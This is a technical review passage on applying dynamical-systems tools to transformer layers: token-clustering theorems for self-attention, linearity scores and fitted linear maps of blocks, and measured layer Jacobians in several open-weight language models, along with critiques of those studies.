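The singular values of single layers don't determine the result either. A and B have the same largest singular value, 2.12, so the two stacks match on this measure at every layer. The largest singular value of a product is at most the product of the layers' largest singular values. The alternating stack reaches this limit because B's output is longest in the direction that A stretches most.

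Singular values also depend on how we measure length. If we record the second coordinate in units 20 times smaller, the largest singular value of A drops from 2.12 to 0.55, while its eigenvalue stays at 0.5. An exponent for a transformer therefore depends on how we measure length in the residual stream, and the effect of that choice does not average out over a short stack.

The exponents can still be informative about trained networks. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, computed the largest one for plain feed-forward classifiers, whose layers also have different weights. In narrow, deep networks trained to separate points in a plane into two classes with a circular boundary, the exponent was highest along ridges that followed the boundary. In a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units trained on handwritten digits, images with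 larger exponents had higher error rates and more uncertain predictions. As a sequence of small changes turned a 9 into a 4, the exponent rose near the boundary between the digits and then fell.

In a recurrent network, saddles mark the boundaries between memories, and here the ridges mark the boundaries between classes. However, the ridges disappeared in very wide networks, which could still classify well. A ridge also shows where the network's classification changes, but not how the layers produce that boundary.

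### Proofs that tokens cluster

Dynamical theory has also produced results about the path itself, for simplified models of attention. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) proved early theorems of this kind for a model with fixed attention weights matrices and no normalization or feed-forward layers. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, then added normalization by placing each token on a unit sphere. Depth becomes continuous time, and token i moves according to

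dx_i/dt = Proj_i( Σ_j a_ij x_j ), with a_ij proportional to exp(β x_i · x_j)

Each token moves toward a weighted average of all tokens, with more weight on the tokens most similar to it. Proj_i removes the part of the motion that would take the token off the sphere, and β sets how strongly attention favours similar tokens.

For two tokens on a circle, separated by an angle δ, the equation reduces to

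dδ/dt = −2 sin δ / (1 + exp(β(1 − cos δ)))

The angle between the tokens is constant only at 0 and 180 degrees, and from anywhere in between it shrinks to 0. The speed depends heavily on β. At a right angle, it shrinks at 0.54 radians per unit of time if β = 1, and at 0.00009 if β = 10. With β = 10, the angle would change by less than a fifth of a degree in 32 units of time, so the right angle is a slow point in the same sense as in recurrent networks.

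With many tokens, too, almost every starting arrangement in three or more dimensions ends with all tokens at a single point. Geshkovski and colleagues note that this conflicts with practice, because the output would then have no diversity. They resolved the conflict with simulations in which tokens quickly formed a few clusters that merged only much later.

Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved that such long-lived clusters exist. Suppose that the tokens start in several small, well-separated patches of the sphere. Tokens in the same patch soon become almost identical, and they stay near their patch for a time of at least

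(ε/n) exp((1 − α)β)

where n is the number of tokens, ε sets the size of the patches and α is the largest inner product between tokens near different patches. In one simulation with five tokens and β = 4, two clusters formed by time 9 and lasted until about 356. The theorem requires separated patches at the start, and many tokens scattered at random on a circle rarely satisfy this condition, although simulations show temporary clusters there too.

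*Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) finds the same two stages when tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, as in language models. It proves the final collapse, and in its simulations the intermediate clusters last until at least time 500.

These results come close to a fixed-point analysis of attention. For discrete time, *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) derives the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at states where every token equals either a shared vector or its opposite. But the models studied apply the same rule at every depth. Tomihari and Karakida (2025) add in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* that the proofs based on an energy function typically require a single attention head, symmetric weight matrices and continuous time.

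### Clustering when the weights differ

Three papers from 2026 let the update rule change from layer to layer. In *Homogenized Transformers*, Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026) drew the weights of every layer and attention head independently at random. As the number of layers grows and each layer's contribution shrinks, the tokens' motion approaches a continuous process that combines an average drift with random pushes shared by all tokens. The tokens can still cluster, even though the weights differ in every layer.

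The process follows the same rule at every depth because all layers draw their weights from the same distribution. Koubbi and colleagues acknowledge that this holds strictly only before training, because training creates correlations between layers. They suggest that models with shared weights approximate trained deep transformers reasonably well, but their theorem does not cover trained weights.

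Fedorov (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, found that tokens can reach a different end state when the value matrices, which determine what each token passes on to the others, are random. Two tokens can settle at opposite points of the sphere with positive probability, depending on the strength of their interaction and the dimension. Opposite points are unstable in the fixed-weight model above.

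*Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) compares a token under changing attention to a ball on a moving hill. If the hill shifts rapidly, the ball can't roll off either side and stays near the middle. Tokens likewise form a cluster near the middle when attention changes rapidly. As in Vinograd's example, this behaviour comes from the rule changing over time, so studying the rule at one moment would miss it.

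The evidence from trained models is mixed. Geshkovski and colleagues found growing clusters across the 24 layers of ALBERT XLarge v2, and stronger clusters when they ran it for 48 layers. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, as the theory assumes, but most language models do not. Farid tested GPT-2, whose layers differ, by averaging the tokens' directions at each layer. The length of this average is 1 if all tokens point the same way and near 0 if they are spread out. With random weights, the length rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the layers, as the theory predicts. In trained GPT-2, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87, so the tokens were already aligned and did not cluster much further.

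### How much of the theory carries over

Farid compiled a table of fifteen concepts from nonlinear dynamics and rated the evidence that each has a counterpart in language models. "Proved" means proved for a mathematical model of the system, "measured" means observed in trained networks, and a question mark means that he found no study. For the path through the layers, nine of the fifteen have some evidence and six have a question mark. The rows closest to fixed-point analysis are these:

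| Concept | Counterpart along the layers | Farid's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | Tokens collapse into a cluster | Proved |
| Fixed point | A few very large activations that barely depend on the input | Measured |
| Jacobian spectrum | Conditions for stable signals at initialization; Jacobians of trained layers | Proved and measured |
| Finite-time Lyapunov exponent | Ridges that separate classes | Measured |
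| Basin of attraction | Class regions bounded by those ridges | Measured |
| Long-lived temporary state | Several clusters that merge very slowly | Proved |
| Saddle | None | No study found |
| Limit cycle | None | No study found |

The empty row for saddles is a serious gap, because saddles explained how the recurrent memory network switched between its memories. The proved entries are also limited, since most of the theory about layers, by Farid's account, concerns networks at initialization or simplified attention. The ridges were measured in fully connected classifiers, not in transformers. The large activations are the best candidate for something like a fixed point in a trained language model, but they make up only a few coordinates of the state.

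Farid's main reservation about the layer analogy is that the pass is short, so attractors and Lyapunov exponents need finite-time versions. He also notes that a sharp phase transition needs a long-time limit, which a short stack lacks. The long-lived clusters describe a short stack better than the final collapse does, since the tokens may still be in clusters after a few dozen layers.

If all layers shared one set of weights, the model would apply the same update repeatedly and would have fixed points whose Jacobian eigenvalues predict what happens over many steps. For language models that repeat a group of layers, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) proves that once the whole group reaches a fixed point, each layer in it has its own fixed point. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that the states of such models tend to approach fixed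 points as the number of repetitions grows.

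## Linear maps fitted across many inputs

Researchers can fit one linear map to each transformer layer and use it for all inputs, much as they used one set of fixed points for every review the sentiment LSTM processed. The fitted map has no base point, and least squares spreads its error over all the activations used for the fit, whereas a Taylor expansion is nearly exact close to the activation chosen as its base point.

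### The linearity score

Razzhigaev and colleagues put the activations entering a layer into a matrix X, with one row per token, and the activations leaving it into a matrix Y. They subtract the mean row from each matrix and divide each by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The linearity score is

score = 1 − min_A |X̃A − Ỹ|²

where X̃ and Ỹ are the centred and scaled matrices and A can be any square matrix of the right size. Since A can absorb any rescaling of X, the score equals the share of the variance in Y that the best matrix explains, which statisticians call R². In every language model they tested, from families that include GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM, the scores were close to 1.

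Much of that score comes from the skip connection. It makes the output Y = X + F, where F is what the block adds to its input. Setting A to the identity matrix, which predicts that the block does nothing, leaves an error of F. If the norm of F is a fifth of the norm of X, the squared error is 0.2² = 4% of the squared norm of X, and the identity scores about 0.96.

Centring can change this figure a lot, because the norms in the score then measure how far tokens lie from their mean. Suppose the input vectors have length 10 and their mean has length 9.8, so each lies about 2 from the mean. An update of length 2 is a fifth of a vector's length but about as large as its distance from the mean. If the updates average to zero and are unrelated to X, the identity explains only half the variance in Y. If every token receives the same update, centring removes it and the identity scores 1.

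Razzhigaev and colleagues attribute the high scores partly to small updates. The scores fell once they subtracted the skip connection because the error was then divided by a smaller number. The best achievable error doesn't change, because a matrix A that predicts F corresponds to a matrix I + A that predicts Y with exactly the same error. If the best matrix leaves an error of 2% of the squared norm of X, and the squared norm of F is 4% of that of X, the score is 0.98 for Y and 0.5 for F. The score for F is more useful because it measures how much of the block's update a matrix can predict.

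That score also depends on training. Razzhigaev and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on four tasks each, and the score for F rose in all 28 cases, by between 0.004 and 0.382.

Mussabayev and Mussabayev (2026), in *MLLM-Microscope*, applied the score to two models that process both images and text, and found almost perfect linearity. Their text sample had 1,563 tokens, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. With fewer tokens than dimensions, some matrix will generally fit the outputs exactly, even if the outputs are random. The image sample avoids this problem because it had 21,964 tokens. Their formula for the score without the skip connection subtracts the scaled input from the scaled output but does not rescale the difference. As written, it equals the ordinary score, because replacing A with I + A turns one formula into the other.

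### Exact fits for single blocks

In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Stuart Whipp fitted a linear map from the input to the output of the feed-forward part of each block, leaving out the skip connection. He used 15,000 to 30,000 tokens of Wikipedia text per block in three small twelve-block models, solved the least-squares problem exactly, and computed R² on held-out tokens.

The R² profile across depth was uneven. In GPT-2, with blocks numbered from 0, R² was 0.79, 0.95 and 0.996 in the first three blocks, fell to 0.22 in block 8 and rose to 0.71 in block 11. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function, but its R² was 0.45 in block 1 and 0.99 in block 11. A block's linearity therefore depends on what it learned, not just on its design. The profiles hardly changed when Whipp replaced Wikipedia with *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles, and their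 correlations with the original profiles were between 0.95 and 0.99.

A high R² can also come mostly from a single direction, because R² gives more weight to outputs that vary more. In GPT-2's block 2, a rank-1 matrix achieved at least 90% of the full fit, and the median output coordinate had an R² of only 0.16, so the matrix describes only one dominant part of what the block does. A matrix describes most of what Pythia's block 0 does, where the overall R² was 0.92, the median coordinate's R² was 0.89, and reaching the same 90% mark took 376 directions.

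Whipp solved for the matrix exactly because gradient descent learns slowly along directions in which the inputs vary little, so it can seriously understate the fit. In GPT-2's block 1, the input variance along the most variable direction was about 30 million times that along the least variable one. After 3,000 training steps, a linear layer had reached an R² of only 0.25, while the exact solution scored 0.95. Whipp estimates that the layer needed about 50,000 steps to converge.

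In *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021) trained linear approximators for the parts of BERT and scored them by the cosine between predicted and actual outputs. They found the feed-forward networks least linear in the middle layers, and replacing these networks with the approximators worked about as well as deleting them. Some of that apparent nonlinearity may come from approximators that had not finished training.

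### Replacing blocks with their fitted maps

A stricter test replaces the block with the fitted matrix in the running model. Whipp measured the effect by perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's predictions. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Block | R² of the fit | Rise in perplexity after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
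| GPT-2 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160m | 0 | 0.92 | 52 |
| Pythia-160m | 1 | 0.45 | 63 |
| llama-160m | 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m | 3 | 0.98 | 40 |
| llama-160m | 10 | 0.56 | 8.8 |

In llama-160m, the block 0 swap had an R² of 0.96 but nearly tripled the model's perplexity from 41, while the swap with an R² of 0.56 added less than 9. The unexplained 4% of the variance in block 0 evidently contains something that later layers depend on. R² doesn't reflect this because it measures the size of the error, not its effect on the output.

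Larger models may be harder to fit. In two feed-forward blocks of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the R² was between 0.04 and 0.07, but Whipp treats this result as only a rough indication.

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) fitted linear maps to whole blocks of Mistral 7B, including attention, after subtracting each block's input from its output. The R² was 0.17 in the first block, 0.58 in block 15 and 0.93 in the last. Replacing the last block with a linear map raised perplexity by only 1.71, but replacing five blocks one after another raised it by 151, and the R² of the fits fell from 0.94 to 0.60. Salfati attributes this to the skip connection, which carries each map's error forward, and to the altered activations, which no longer resemble those on which the later maps would fit well.

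### Maps that skip layers

A regression can also span several layers. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) took one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and fitted a matrix from every layer to every later layer. On held-out sentences, these matrices were more accurate than the identity map, which leaves the earlier vector unchanged, throughout a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and a 24-layer version of BERT.

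Yom Din and colleagues then used the maps to the last layer to predict the next token from earlier layers. In the early layers of GPT-2, the top token from the fitted map matched the model's eventual choice 28% to 45% of the time. Up to layer 44, the fitted map beat the identity map by more than 20 percentage points. They conclude that the model has more linear structure than the skip connection alone explains, and they leave the reason open.

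The maps act on one position at a time, so they can't include information that attention brings in from other tokens in the skipped layers. Surprisingly, a linear replacement still worked better for attention than for any other part of the block. Yom Din and colleagues speculate that most of the mixing between tokens happens early. The maps were less accurate on kinds of text they weren't fitted on. For GPT-2, fitting on news and testing on Wikipedia, or the reverse, lowered agreement with the model's choice by 5.5% to 8%.

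Multiplying the linear maps fitted to each of 32 layers doesn't generally give the map that a researcher would fit across all 32, whereas the Jacobians of successive layers do multiply to the Jacobian of the whole. Suppose that one layer cubes its input and the next takes the cube root, so the final output equals the original input. For the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the best slope is 3.4 for the first layer and 0.262 for the second. Their product is 0.889, but a direct fit across both layers gives exactly 1. For an input of 2, the derivatives of the two layers are 12 and 1/12, which multiply to 1.

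### Whether layers share an update rule

Fixed-point analysis can find one map that the network applies repeatedly, but fitting a separate matrix for every layer does not. Zhao and colleagues found a hint that layers might be interchangeable. When they swapped two adjacent layers of BERT, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell by only 2% on average, from 80%. They attributed this mainly to skip connections. If two layers each add a small update, the sum is nearly the same in either order, even when the updates are unrelated. The small drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the layers apply the same map.

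Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers*. They used DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer with twelve layers, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a language model processes tokens. They measured how similar each token's vector was from one layer to another and found that the layers fell into a few consecutive groups. They then trained a copy with only one block per group, repeated as many times as the group had layers, to reproduce the original's activations at every layer. With three groups, the first block ran seven times, the second three times and the third twice.

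| Model | Distinct blocks | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated-block copy | 2 | 81.2% |
| Repeated-block copy | 3 | 83.0% |
| Repeated-block copy | 4 | 83.2% |
| DINOv2 | 12 | 84.5% |

A swap test on DINOv2 itself supports the grouping. Replacing a layer with another from its group preserved accuracy, but replacing it with one from a different group made the model collapse. The skip connection alone would not produce that difference.

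However, the copies do not fully establish that the layers share a rule. Each repeated block also receives the number of the layer it copies, and a small network turns that number into factors that rescale the block's outputs. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the copy a non-autonomous system. During development, the layer number raised accuracy only from 72.7% to 75.2%, but the final copies all use it. Copies also reproduced the activations of untrained vision transformers better than those of trained ones, so a good copy does not prove that training produced a repeated algorithm.

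Training the copy on its own outputs was essential. When the block always received the correct activations during training, the finished copy scored only 3.9%. The linearized sentiment LSTM had a milder version of the same problem.

Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, trained models from scratch with a single block repeated at every layer. A medium-sized version scored 77.9% on ImageNet, against 78.9% for an ordinary model with ten times the parameters. A narrow version scored 68.1%, against 78.2%. A repeated block can thus replace separate layers when the vectors are wide enough, but this does not show that separately trained layers converge on one rule.

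### Fitted dynamics over depth

Jacobs and colleagues also studied the path through the layers as a dynamical system. The length of each token's vector grew steadily with depth, which rules out an ordinary fixed point, so they followed only the vector's direction. The cosine between its direction at each layer and its direction at the last layer rose along an S-shaped curve and levelled off near 1. They call this a directional fixed point. The curve must end at exactly 1 because the final point compares the last layer with itself, so only the levelling off before the end is informative.

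A perturbation test gives better evidence. After a small random vector was added at one layer, the direction of the patch tokens moved back toward its original path. This is partly because the token vectors grow, and a displacement of constant size makes a smaller angle with a longer vector. The class token, which collects the information for the final label, instead became more sensitive to perturbations in late layers.

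Finally, they fitted one linear map to all the steps between layers, using a method from fluid mechanics called dynamic mode decomposition. For each kind of token, they averaged the vectors in a layer, scaled the average to length 1 and looked for a matrix A of rank 10 with

x(l+1) ≈ A x(l) at every layer l

The eigenvalues lay just inside the unit circle, close to the positive real axis, and those of the class token were closest to 1. Jacobs and colleagues interpreted this as slow contraction with a long memory for the class token.

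This is the closest that work on fitted maps comes to the eigenvalue analysis of a recurrent network, but it is weaker evidence. The path has far fewer layers than dimensions, so a matrix of unrestricted rank could generally reproduce it exactly even if the layers shared no rule. Limiting the rank to 10 only partly solves this problem. A skip connection would also produce eigenvalues near 1 if each layer changed the state only slightly. In the LSTM, by contrast, an eigenvalue near 1 came from the Jacobian of an update that the network repeats.

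### Hewitt's objection

Some researchers argue that the residual stream is linear because its final state is a sum of contributions. John Hewitt objects in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that this sum is of almost no use to researchers. If someone adds a vector v to the state at one layer, every later layer receives a different input and computes a different contribution. The final state changes by v plus the changes in all the later contributions, and nothing in the sum limits the size of those changes.

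If each of two layers adds the square of its input to that input, a run that starts at 1 goes to 2 and then 6, while a run that starts at 2 goes to 6 and then 42. Every update is an addition, yet the difference between the runs grows from 1 to 36. Hewitt points out that the final state of a network without skip connections is also a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with weight 1 on the last layer and 0 on the others. Having a final state that is a weighted sum of layer outputs therefore doesn't distinguish transformers from other networks.

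Researchers who rely on measured fits can reply that they did not infer linearity from the sum. An R² of 0.99 on held-out tokens is an observation about a trained model, regardless of what its architecture permits. Hewitt accepts this kind of evidence and asks that methods be judged by their empirical results. He also suggests that skip connections may help training find functions in which adding a vector has a predictable effect.

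This reply is limited, though, because the maps were fitted to activations that ordinary texts produce, and adding a vector can push the state outside that range. When Salfati replaced five blocks with linear maps that fit well, the maps' errors alone were enough to ruin the model. Finding the effect of an added vector therefore requires adding it and measuring the result.

### What a good fit implies about the derivative

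A linear fit can be almost perfect while the derivative at individual inputs is far from the fitted slope. For example, if f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x) and the inputs are spread around zero with a variance of 1, the best line has slope 1 and an R² of 0.995, because the sine term is small. But the derivative is 1 + 5 cos(50x), which ranges from −4 to 6. The fitted line predicts the difference in output between two inputs a distance of 1 apart to within 0.2, but it does not predict how the output responds to a change of 0.01.

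A line fitted across many inputs can also miss structure that the derivative at a single input captures. For the absolute value |x| and the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, the best-fitting line is flat and explains none of the variation in the output. The derivative at 2 is 1, and the linear approximation there is exact for every positive input.

Under one condition, the fitted matrix does equal an average of derivatives. Let h be a layer's input, with covariance Σ, and let w be the update that the layer adds. If h follows a Gaussian distribution, then by a result called Stein's lemma

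E[w (h − μ)ᵀ] Σ⁻¹ = E[∂w/∂h]

where μ is the mean of h and E denotes an average over inputs. The left side is the least-squares matrix, and the right side is the mean Jacobian. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) uses the same kind of assumption to derive exact formulas for the best linear and quadratic approximations of small networks. Adversarial examples built from those approximations, which are inputs altered to cause errors, also fooled the original image classifiers. In that setting, a fit predicted how the network responds to deliberate changes.

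Activations in a trained transformer are far from Gaussian. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained language models of GPT-2's size and compared the least-squares matrix with the mean Jacobian for their layers. The cosine between the two matrices was 0.44 on real activations and 0.98 on synthetic Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance. A cosine of 1 would mean that the matrices were proportional. The layers were the same in both cases, so the gap comes from the shape of the distribution of real activations.

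A fitted matrix therefore can't replace an averaged Jacobian, let alone the Jacobian at a particular prompt. It also lacks the Jacobian's entries for how a change at one token affects another, because the fits in this section map each position's vector to a vector at the same position.

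## Layer Jacobians measured in trained language models

A fitted matrix describes how a layer treats ordinary text on average, while the layer's Jacobian describes how it responds to a small change at one particular activation. The software used to train neural networks can compute the Jacobian exactly, but the full matrix is very large. For a ten-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, the Jacobian of one block has 40,960 rows and 40,960 columns, or about 1.7 billion entries. Researchers therefore compute only part of it, such as the entries for one token, or a summary such as the largest singular value. Studies that computed different parts or summaries have reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

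### Three models, block by block

In May 2026, Fernando and Guitchounts published measurements for every block of three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. The Llama and OLMo models have the same depth and width, while Gemma has 42 blocks and 2,560 numbers per token. For OLMo they used three checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved before the first training step, after 471,000 steps and after about 1.41 million. The untrained copy has the same design but random weights, so any property it already has cannot be a result of training.

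They recorded the residual stream at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia texts. For each block, they computed the Jacobian at each of the 1,000 activations and averaged the results.

One of their measures, self-alignment, compares the 64 input directions that a matrix stretches most with the directions of the resulting outputs. It is 1 if both sets span the same subspace, as they generally do for a symmetric matrix, and about 0.016 if they are unrelated. The non-normal matrix from the background section, with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.25), stretches a direction close to (0, 1) most and maps it to one close to (1, 0), so its self-alignment is 0.03 if we count only that direction.

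| Model | Early blocks | Middle blocks | Late blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

Self-alignment rises with depth in all three trained models. In Llama's first five blocks, the largest singular value was about a million times the smallest, whereas a rotation preserves lengths and so has equal singular values. These blocks read from one set of directions and write to another. Self-alignment in the late blocks averages 0.56, well below the value of 1 for a symmetric matrix. Fernando and Guitchounts call the early blocks "near-pure rotators" and the late ones near-symmetric, but these measurements don't fit either label well.

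Much of the symmetry in late blocks comes from the skip connection. With the identity matrix subtracted, Llama's self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 at every depth. The main change with depth was in the norm of the block's own contribution, which fell from 0.96 to 0.52 of the full Jacobian's norm. The untrained model also fits this explanation, because its blocks add only small updates, which leaves each Jacobian close to the identity. Training moved the Jacobians of the early and middle blocks furthest from the identity.

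### The composed map

Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of successive blocks to follow a small change from any layer to the end. They summarized each product by its effective rank,

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), with p_i = σ_i² / Σ σ_j²

where σ_i is the ith singular value. A matrix that stretches 50 directions equally and erases the rest has an effective rank of 50.

In Llama, the effective rank of the Jacobian was about 436 for the last block and 6.7 for all 32 blocks together. It was 5.9 for all of Gemma. In OLMo it was about 42 for the trained model and about 326 for the untrained one, so depth alone does not explain the drop. Golden reported a similar drop for detached Jacobians.

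To save computation, Fernando and Guitchounts kept only the 512 largest singular values for Llama, so no effective rank could exceed 512. Dropping small singular values can only lower the effective rank, so the true figure for Llama's last block is higher than 436 and the fall to 6.7 is steeper than reported. With every singular value included, the last block of untrained OLMo had an effective rank of about 4,006. Fernando and Guitchounts describe trained OLMo's effective rank of 42 as two orders of magnitude below initialization, but that is true only in comparison with this single block. Between the untrained and trained composed maps, the effective rank falls from 326 to 42, or about eightfold, though the true fall may be larger because of the cap of 512.

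They also write that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive the pass, but the effective rank of 6.7 means only that about seven directions dominate the output when the input changes at random. A matrix that stretches one direction a hundredfold and leaves 99 others unchanged has an effective rank of 1.1, yet all 100 survive. Contrary to what they suggest, effective rank does not limit how many separate features the model can carry forward.

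### Removing the non-normal part

The next experiment asked what produces the collapse. Any square matrix J can be written in Schur form,

J = Q (Λ + N) Q\*

where Q is a change to orthonormal coordinates and Q\* reverses it, Λ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and N has entries only above the diagonal. N is zero exactly when J is normal. The matrix with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.25) is already in this form: Λ holds 0.5 and 0.25, and N holds the 4. Shrinking the 4 to zero keeps both eigenvalues and raises the effective rank from 1.00 to 1.65.

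Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied N by a factor between 0 and 2 in every block, recomposed the stack and measured its effective rank. As controls, they replaced N with random numbers of the same total size, or replaced Q with a random change of coordinates.

| Change to every block | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B, trained | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 55.5 | 5.9 |
| N removed | 45.4 | 314 | 39.3 |
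| N doubled | 2.5 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| N replaced with random numbers | 216 | 349 | – |
| Q replaced at random | 16.5 | 305 | – |

(The figures for unchanged blocks differ from 6.7 and 42, presumably because the two calculations truncate the products differently.)

Removing N raised the effective rank about sixfold in all three trained models but hardly changed it in untrained OLMo. Replacing N with a random one of equal size also raised the rank, so the rank collapse depends on the particular N that training produced. In OLMo, the collapse also depends on the coordinates Q, because replacing them with random coordinates restored almost the full rank. In Llama, most of the collapse remained with random coordinates.

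The eigenvalues still account for part of the result. Without N, OLMo returned to 314, close to its untrained value, but Llama and Gemma reached only 45 and 39. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that non-normal structure is central to the computation in the residual stream. However, their experiment shows only what makes the composed matrix low-rank. They altered a product of matrices and never ran a language model with the altered blocks, so they did not test whether the model's predictions depend on that structure.

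### One token in isolation

The measurement has a larger limitation, because Fernando and Guitchounts took the last token's activation from a full text but passed it through a copy of the block with no other tokens present. With a single token, attention gives that token a weight of exactly 1, whatever its vector is. The attention part then reduces to normalization followed by a fixed matrix, with no influence from earlier tokens.

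The resulting matrix is the exact Jacobian of a function that the model did not compute on that text. In the real forward pass, the token attended to the whole context, and changing its vector would also have changed the attention weights. The isolated block also does not output the activation at which the next Jacobian was computed. The product of these matrices is therefore not the Jacobian of an actual forward pass, which trajectory linearization requires.

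Averaging adds another problem. The eigenvalues and self-alignment scores come from the mean Jacobian, which can be symmetric even if the layer doesn't act symmetrically on any one input. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (4, 1) are both strongly non-normal, and each has 1 as its only eigenvalue. Their mean has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), which is symmetric, with eigenvalues 3 and −1. Averaging also cancels the parts of a block's response that vary between texts but keeps the identity from the skip connection, which could account for some of the apparent symmetry in late layers. The condition numbers don't have this problem because they come from the Jacobians of single texts.

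Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that they used only last tokens from one dataset, and they expect their findings to hold elsewhere. The untrained control shows that training changes these matrices in a consistent way, but not that the same pattern would appear with the context present.

### How many eigenvalues a random matrix has off the real line

About 98% of the layer Jacobians' eigenvalues are complex, at every layer of every model. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs a ± bi, and each pair corresponds to a plane in which the matrix rotates vectors while stretching or shrinking them. Fernando and Guitchounts infer that trained transformers process information through rotation at every depth. Singular values cannot show this rotation.

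Random matrices have almost the same percentage of complex eigenvalues. Edelman, Kostlan and Shub (1994), in *How many eigenvalues of a random matrix are real?*, proved that an n × n matrix of independent, normally distributed entries has on average about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues when n is large. That is about 51 for n = 4,096, which leaves 98.8% complex, and about 40 for Gemma's 2,560 dimensions, which leaves 98.4%.

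The formula does not depend much on the distribution of the entries, as numerical experiments by Edelman and colleagues suggested. By 2016, according to *Complex Random Matrices have no Real Eigenvalues* (2016), Tao and Vu had proved the formula for a wider class of distributions, but it was still an open problem whether matrices whose entries are all 1 or −1 have even two real eigenvalues with high probability. *The Number of Real Eigenvalues of a Random Sign Matrix* (2026) proves that these matrices follow the same formula. All these results assume independent entries, which a trained Jacobian does not have, so they are a baseline rather than a model of a trained layer.

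The skip connection adds 1 to every eigenvalue, which leaves the number of real eigenvalues unchanged, so it does not affect the comparison. A block that adds a tiny random update to its input would therefore also have about 98.8% complex eigenvalues, even though it barely rotates anything. For example, an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.001i rotates its plane by only 0.06 degrees.

If exactly 98% of its eigenvalues were complex, each Llama block would have about 82 real ones. A random matrix of the same size would have about 51 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.5 by a variance formula that *Complex Random Matrices have no Real Eigenvalues* attributes to Forrester and Nagao. By this count, trained blocks would be slightly less rotational than random matrices. The size of the imaginary parts is better evidence for learned rotation. In untrained OLMo, the eigenvalues cluster tightly around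 1 beyond the first layer, and after training they spread widely across the complex plane.

### Two kinds of alignment between layers

Two studies seem to disagree about whether the Jacobians of different layers align. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, found strong alignment in more than 30 language models that was absent before training. Fernando and Guitchounts found that adjacent layers align about as well as random subspaces.

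Aubry and colleagues ran full prompts, took the Jacobian of each block without the skip connection, and split it by token. One piece describes how the last token's input affects its own output. They then asked whether the leading singular vectors of one layer also work for another. If U' and V' hold the top K output and input directions of layer l', they computed

A = U'ᵀ J_l V'

and compared A with the diagonal matrix of layer l's own top K singular values. A perfect match gives a coupling score of 1. The score is high when both layers read from the same directions and write to the same directions.

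Fernando and Guitchounts compared the top 64 directions that one layer writes to with the top 64 that the next layer reads from. Their score is high when each layer's strongest output directions align with the next layer's most sensitive input directions.

One of these properties can hold without the other. Suppose two layers have updates with the same Jacobian, whose rows are (0, 1) and (0, 0). Each layer reads the second coordinate and writes to the first. Their coupling is a perfect 1 because the matrices are identical, but the output direction (1, 0) has no overlap with the input direction (0, 1). Including the skip connection adds the identity, which gives rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The strongest input and output directions of this matrix have an overlap score of 0.8, so the result can also depend on whether the skip connection is included.

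| | Aubry and colleagues | Fernando and Guitchounts |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Full prompt | One token alone |
| Matrix | Jacobian at each prompt, skip connection removed | Mean Jacobian, with and without the skip connection |
| Layers compared | All pairs | Adjacent pairs |
| Directions compared | Input with input, output with output | Output with the next layer's input |
| Result | Strong alignment after training | Close to chance, with an exception in OLMo |

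Fernando and Guitchounts measured a score of 0.016 in Llama, equal to chance, and 0.019 without the skip connection. In trained OLMo without the skip connection, the score reached 0.060, nearly four times chance, and rose to between 0.09 and 0.15 in layers 6 to 14. They still conclude that blocks mostly use a shared workspace independently.

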